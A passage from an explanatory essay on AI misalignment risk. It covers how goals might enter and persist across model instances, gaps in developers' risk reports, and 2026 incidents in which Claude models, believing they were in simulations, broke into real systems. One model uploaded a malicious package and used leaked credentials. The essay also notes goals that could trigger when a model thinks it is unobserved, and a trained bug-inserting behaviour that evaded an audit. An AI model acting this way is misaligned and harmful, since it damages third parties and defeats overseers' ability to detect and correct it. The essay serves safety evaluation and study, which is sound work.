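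Anthropic could point out that earlier models never spread goals in this way. Mallen considers this weak evidence about the next model, because greater capability is what would let goals spread. He also doubts that attempts would begin at random moments and therefore mostly fail. An instance with no good opportunity may not try, so attempts could be concentrated where they are likely to succeed. This seems to be his stronger point, because it undermines both the formula for $C$ and the calculation about repeated attacks, which assume that entry and opportunity are independent.

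### How risk reports treat spread

Mallen mainly objects that the April report discusses spread in one section but leaves it out of the overall assessment. He asks Redwood Research's readers at Anthropic to add a separate pathway for it. He also wants the company to assess whether a model's motives stay stable over a deployment, instead of assuming that its initial motives are representative.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's summary, lists the eight pathways the report considers. Six are from April, and the two new ones concern research at other AI developers and decisions by major governments. None of the eight is the spread of goals between instances. The report's most important claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so serious misalignment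 would leave evidence.

The August report also claims that a model is highly unlikely to become misaligned across many contexts in deployment if no such misalignment appeared in training. That comes close to rejecting the deployment route. Anthropic makes similar claims about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence.

Misalignment confined to a few contexts may be more dangerous than it seems. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a review of Anthropic's August report, points out that the triggering context could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or an opportunity to gain a great deal. A goal with such a trigger would be rare on average but present in the sessions where it could do the most harm. Anthropic's April report had acknowledged that good opportunities and the tendency to take them might be correlated. In August the company raised its overall rating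 of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

Other companies had published less on the subject by May 2026. According to Redwood Research, Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of how the company might lose control of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave considerably more relevant evidence, and Meta's report on Muse Spark combined its evidence into an overall assessment. None of the four discussed how misalignment might spread during deployment.

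### Entry and persistence in Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

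These incidents weren't scheming. In each, individual instances were working on the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond it, no coordination and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The incidents still help show which property the audits had failed to test.

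The most obvious gap was in testing for entry. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that combined signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to commit a severely harmful act roughly 80% of the time. At that rate, three runs of such an exercise would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

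Sampling more widely would have been a poor substitute for that test. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This isn't a precise rate, because the search missed some transcripts and the models and tasks varied, but it shows that an average can be a poor guide to one kind of situation.

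The audits probably missed persistence as well. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. When researchers gave separate instances of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context, those instances were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the runs. Something in the accumulated context, perhaps the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, seems to have sustained the bias. A one-step test would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. A persistent way of interpreting the evidence, rather than a new goal, kept a harmful course of action going.

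The models also differed in what made them stop. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic reran parts of that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original exit may have been luck. A single observation is a weak basis for estimating either $q$ from exits or $e$ from entries.

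The incidents also bear on the dispute about noticing. As thezvi points out, Anthropic found the first three only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This shows that readable evidence can go unnoticed for months when nobody looks at it. It doesn't refute the argument in section 5.5.3, because that argument concerns goals spreading through internal use, and because the April report had said that its main automated checks didn't cover most evaluations.

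### What each view implies for testing

If reachability matters more, testers should search for the inputs that bring out the worst behaviour. *Eliciting bad contexts* considers how testers with access to a model's weights and internal activity could find small changes to an input that make the output as harmful as possible. Testers could also identify internal patterns connected with unwanted behaviour and search many natural inputs for ones that activate them. Natural inputs are more informative about accidents because an ordinary user might supply them.

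Such a search can show that a goal is reachable, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the goal arises. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog urges caution about its own frequency estimates because the researchers were looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. If one model fails less often than another, the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario that affects it most.

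If stability matters more, testers need both continuation tests and tests over several sessions that share a memory. CSIS warns that short benchmarks may miss what happens over repeated interactions. For example, in an exercise described in Anthropic's April report, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit failed to detect this behaviour, although audits had found misaligned models in every earlier exercise. Training had put the behaviour into the weights, so it isn't a goal that arose in deployment, but an audit that starts every test with an empty memory would miss both.

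Assessing stability, as Mallen requests, requires testing after release too. A company could regularly load its current instructions and memory files into fresh instances and repeat the tests it ran before release. If the results get worse while the weights stay the same, the instructions or memory files are the likely cause.

The length of the plan a company is worried about can be used to set a target for persistence tests. Suppose the company wants an instance that has entered a goal state to have less than a 1% chance of completing a 200-turn plan. The exit rate must then be at least 2.3% per turn, so fewer than about a third of continuation runs should still be in the goal state after 50 turns. A few dozen runs can give a rough answer for one kind of starting transcript. Ruling out entry by sampling takes far more sessions. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million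 sessions enter the goal state would take about three million sessions with no entries.
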